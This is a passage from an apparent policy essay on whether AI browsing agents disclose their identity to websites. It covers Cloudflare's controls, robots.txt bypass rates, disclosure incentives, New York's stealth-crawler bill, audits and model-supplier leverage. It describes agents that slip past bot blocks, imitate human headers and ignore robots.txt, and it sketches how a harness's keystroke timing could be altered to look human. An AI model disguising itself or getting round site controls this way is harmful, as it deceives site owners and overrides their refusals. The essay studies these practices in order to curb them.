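These figures resemble the bottom right corner of the payoff table, where everybody hides, but they may understate disclosure. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and didn't test the agents, so an agent in the first row may disclose more than its developer has written down. Thirteen of the 30 are also tools that companies use to automate internal work, and their developers often leave disclosure to the business that uses them. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* notes that the figures describe the products at the end of 2025. Several companies have started to sign requests since then.

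The six products with Chrome-like strings imitate people only in their headers and addresses, not in how they click or type. An agent built on Chrome's open-source code and run on the user's computer has both without any effort by its developer. The intent is clearer with Browser Use, whose developer advertises that the agent can bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human", so at least some customers must want that.

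The figures suggest that many developers never decided to hide their agents, although the model treats hiding as a decision. An agent goes unidentified unless somebody makes the effort to identify it. This is mildly encouraging, because a developer who hasn't thought about disclosure should be easier to persuade than one who sells ways to evade detection.

### Cloudflare's controls and seven agents

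Wang and colleagues ran a small test of how sites treat agents that declare themselves. They turned on both of Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, one that blocks particular bots by name and a single switch for blocking all AI crawlers. Then they sent seven agents to do the flight, shopping and forum tasks.

Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, the one agent listed in its directory of verified bots. Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare probably recognized Manus because it identified itself. The other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude and Comet were running on the researchers' own computers and were able to continue. Sites that relied on these controls would have stopped none of the agents that didn't identify themselves.

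ChatGPT Agent complicates that reading. Staufer and colleagues identify it as the only product that signs its requests, and it still completed its tasks even though Cloudflare blocked some requests under the name ChatGPT-User. So only one of the two agents that identified themselves in some way failed. A site owner who had chosen to keep out all AI bots would have wanted to stop all seven agents, so the fault was in the controls, which missed six that the researchers' own classifier recognized from their behavior.

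Developers will still notice the result. Sites could catch far more undisguised agents by recording behavior, but a developer deciding whether to register an agent will care about the defenses sites have installed.

### The precedent of robots.txt

The web already has a voluntary norm that bots obey sites' robots.txt files. For three decades, only goodwill has made them comply. *terms.txt* calls such files "declarations with nothing behind them".

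TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, regularly publishes measurements. The first two rows below come from its *State of the Bots* (2025), the third from Digiday, and the fourth from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

| Period | What TollBit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | AI bots' requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
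| Spring 2025 | The same | 13.3% |
| Late 2025 | The same | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | AI page fetchers that reached disallowed addresses on European sites | About 15% |

The last figure covers only Europe and only programs that fetch a page when a user asks a question, so it doesn't show that bots have become more compliant. Three of those programs, including ChatGPT-User, reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. TollBit would profit from stricter rules, which is reason to treat its numbers with some caution. However, an academic source, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), supports the general pattern. It cites a controlled test on researchers' own servers, in which compliance depended on the type of bot.

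The companies mostly decided that robots.txt didn't cover them, rather than announcing that they would break it. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that in December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply. OpenAI now says the rules may not apply when a person has requested the page. Google took a similar position on Google-Agent in March 2026, and Perplexity says its own fetcher generally ignores robots.txt. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it. TollBit counts any request to a disallowed URL as a bypass, whatever the company's documented policy.

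A disclosure norm could weaken in the same way. A developer could accept that "bots" must identify themselves but argue that an assistant in the user's own browser isn't a bot. The norm would have to explicitly cover agents acting for a user.

In another respect, the precedent is less discouraging than it looks. TollBit could count these visits because the bots identified themselves. ChatGPT-User did so even as it fetched pages against sites' wishes, so its developer had stopped obeying refusals but still disclosed the bot's identity. This fits the model, because a developer loses nothing by disclosing while the refusal is only a line in robots.txt, but loses access once a firewall enforces it.

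The counts also miss every bot that hides, and they make newer bots look better behaved because, as PPC Land points out, a bot can't break a rule nobody has written for it. Only 9 percent of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America. Sites write the most rules for the best-known declared bots, which gives developers another small reason not to declare theirs.

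### Better access for agents that identify themselves

Sites can change the calculation most directly by letting in more of the agents that sign, but they can also make visits easier for those agents. If a site still blocked 40 percent of declared agents but let the rest order without captchas or extra pages, each completed order would use less computing time, so it might be worth 1.4 to the developer. Declaring would then bring 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, slightly more than the 0.8 from hiding.

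Cloudflare says it wants this kind of bargain. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* promised a web where honesty earns a bot "more access, not less". To become verified, an operator has to represent itself honestly and not abuse its access.

But the same announcement reduced what agents gain from being verified. Cloudflare used to admit verified bots by default. Now verification only makes a bot eligible, and whether it gets in depends on the site owner's settings for its category. Since September 15, the default settings for new Cloudflare domains have blocked agents on pages with ads, because Cloudflare reasons that ads are meant for people to see. Unless the owner changes the setting, those pages block an honest agent just as they block an unverified bot that Cloudflare recognizes, while an agent that Cloudflare doesn't recognize gets in.

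Lee and Becker see a similar problem among crawlers. When an established search company uses one bot for both search and AI training, sites can't refuse training without disappearing from search. They write that the established company's advantage gives newcomers a reason to be evasive. Cloudflare now treats such a bot according to all its purposes, so a site that blocks training also blocks Googlebot unless the owner opts out.

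Some sites have their own reasons to admit agents. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton that found news publishers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. That finding is about crawlers, which can send readers back to a site, not agents. A shopping agent brings an order, so a small shop should also want to admit it. A news site gains much less from an agent that summarizes an article, and will probably want payment.

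### Penalties

The most effective penalty may be the loss of a good reputation. Lee and Becker say that a bot that abuses sites' stated preferences will lose its verified status across the more than 20 percent of web domains that use Cloudflare, and call this "a deterrent with teeth". The model supports their claim. If losing that status meant 1,000 fewer completed tasks for a developer, and sites blocked 40 percent of declared agents, the developer would gain by hiding only if sites caught fewer than about one in 2,500 hidden visits.

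The threat of losing registered status deters only developers who have that status and get better access to websites from it. A developer who never registered is no worse off after being caught. Better access and penalties therefore depend on each other, because the access is what a developer stands to lose.

New York's legislature passed a bill to fine operators of "stealth crawlers" on June 5, 2026, and it was still awaiting the governor's signature in mid-October, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*. The *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (New York State Assembly, 2026) would require software that visits a news site to give its name, version and company in its user-agent string, and to disclose every purpose the content could serve. The state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation if an operator's undisclosed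 crawler burdened a news site or harmed it economically.

The bill explicitly names AI agents, so it would apply more broadly than most existing disclosure laws. Its definition may be too broad, because it covers any "client" or "user agent" that accesses a website, and those terms also describe an ordinary browser used by a person.

Martinez and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't say what counts as a single violation, and the fine's effect depends heavily on that definition. Suppose a large developer's agents make a million hidden visits a day to news sites, and each completed task is worth 10 cents. With the starting numbers, its agents complete 200,000 more tasks a day by hiding than they would by declaring themselves, which is worth $20,000. If a day of hiding is one violation, the developer can pay the $15,000 fine and still gain $5,000. A hobbyist with a hundred visits a day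 would gain $2 and risk the same fine. If every visit is a separate violation, the large developer could owe $15 billion for one day.

News organizations could also get subpoenas that require internet providers to identify a suspected violator before any lawsuit begins. That would address the attribution problem, but if the agent runs in a user's own browser, the provider's records would identify the user rather than the agent's developer.

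The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a federal bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would create a similar duty to disclose identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Deceptive AI Web Crawlers Targeted Through Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Martinez and colleagues consider the federal bill broader than New York's.

Broadcasters supported the New York bill. Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) quotes the president of their state association, who complained that bots besiege news websites and that many don't announce themselves. TollBit went further, arguing that no automated visitor has a legitimate reason to present itself as human.

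The Electronic Frontier Foundation disagrees. *"Stealth Crawlers" Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (Noble, 2026) describes these programs as ordinary tools for collecting public data. *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026) reports that the foundation and other civil-society groups urged New York's governor to reject the bill, arguing that it would harm free expression. TollBit's absolute rule would also forbid the unannounced audits described earlier. Exempting them would meet part of the objection, but somebody would have to decide who qualified.

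### Audits

Checking whether an agent identifies itself is much easier than detecting a hidden one, because testers who send the agent to their own website already know which visits it made. Wang and colleagues gave every trial its own secret page address to keep other visitors out of the results. They also published their code, which an auditor could reuse to read the headers of every major agent each month. In the example of the two companies, monthly checks would expose a cheater well within the six months.

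Auditing is difficult because developers can choose which requests to sign. A company could sign every request to small, unfamiliar sites, including the auditor's, and leave requests to shops known to block agents unsigned. When an agent runs on the user's computer, an auditor can record its traffic while it visits real shops. When it runs in the developer's cloud, only the developer and the shop see the requests, so the auditor would need the shop's logs.

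Asking the developers is no substitute. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products.

### The companies that supply the models

Almost all of the 30 products run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore make disclosure a condition of using their models and cut off developers who ignored it. It is also far easier for three companies to agree on a norm and monitor each other than it is for hundreds.

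Model suppliers have limited control. A supplier receives the screenshots and the action requests, so it might notice a developer instructing the model to evade a bot check. It doesn't see the headers that the harness sends to the website, so it would have to rely on audits to learn whether the agent signed its requests. Nine of the products let customers choose among models from different companies, and a supplier that enforced the rule alone could lose those customers to rivals. Suppliers therefore face the same two-company dilemma as developers. They also sell agents of their own, and would find it hard to demand signatures from customers while leaving some of their own requests unsigned.

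This kind of control doesn't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers can write conditions into a license, but they can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. A developer can combine such a model with an open-source harness, and seven of the 30 products have one. The only thing anyone can then withhold from the developer is access to websites.

Suppliers could instead promise not to train their models to imitate human input. That might be worth doing for the sake of the models' honesty, but it would do little to keep agents recognizable. Anyone with a copy of Skyvern's code, for example, could change a few lines to replace its 10-millisecond delay between keystrokes with random delays averaging 120 milliseconds, like the students'. The supplier would have kept its promise, but the website would record typing much closer to a person's. A norm that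 requires a signature on every request applies to whatever reaches the website, so changing the harness or the model doesn't get around it.
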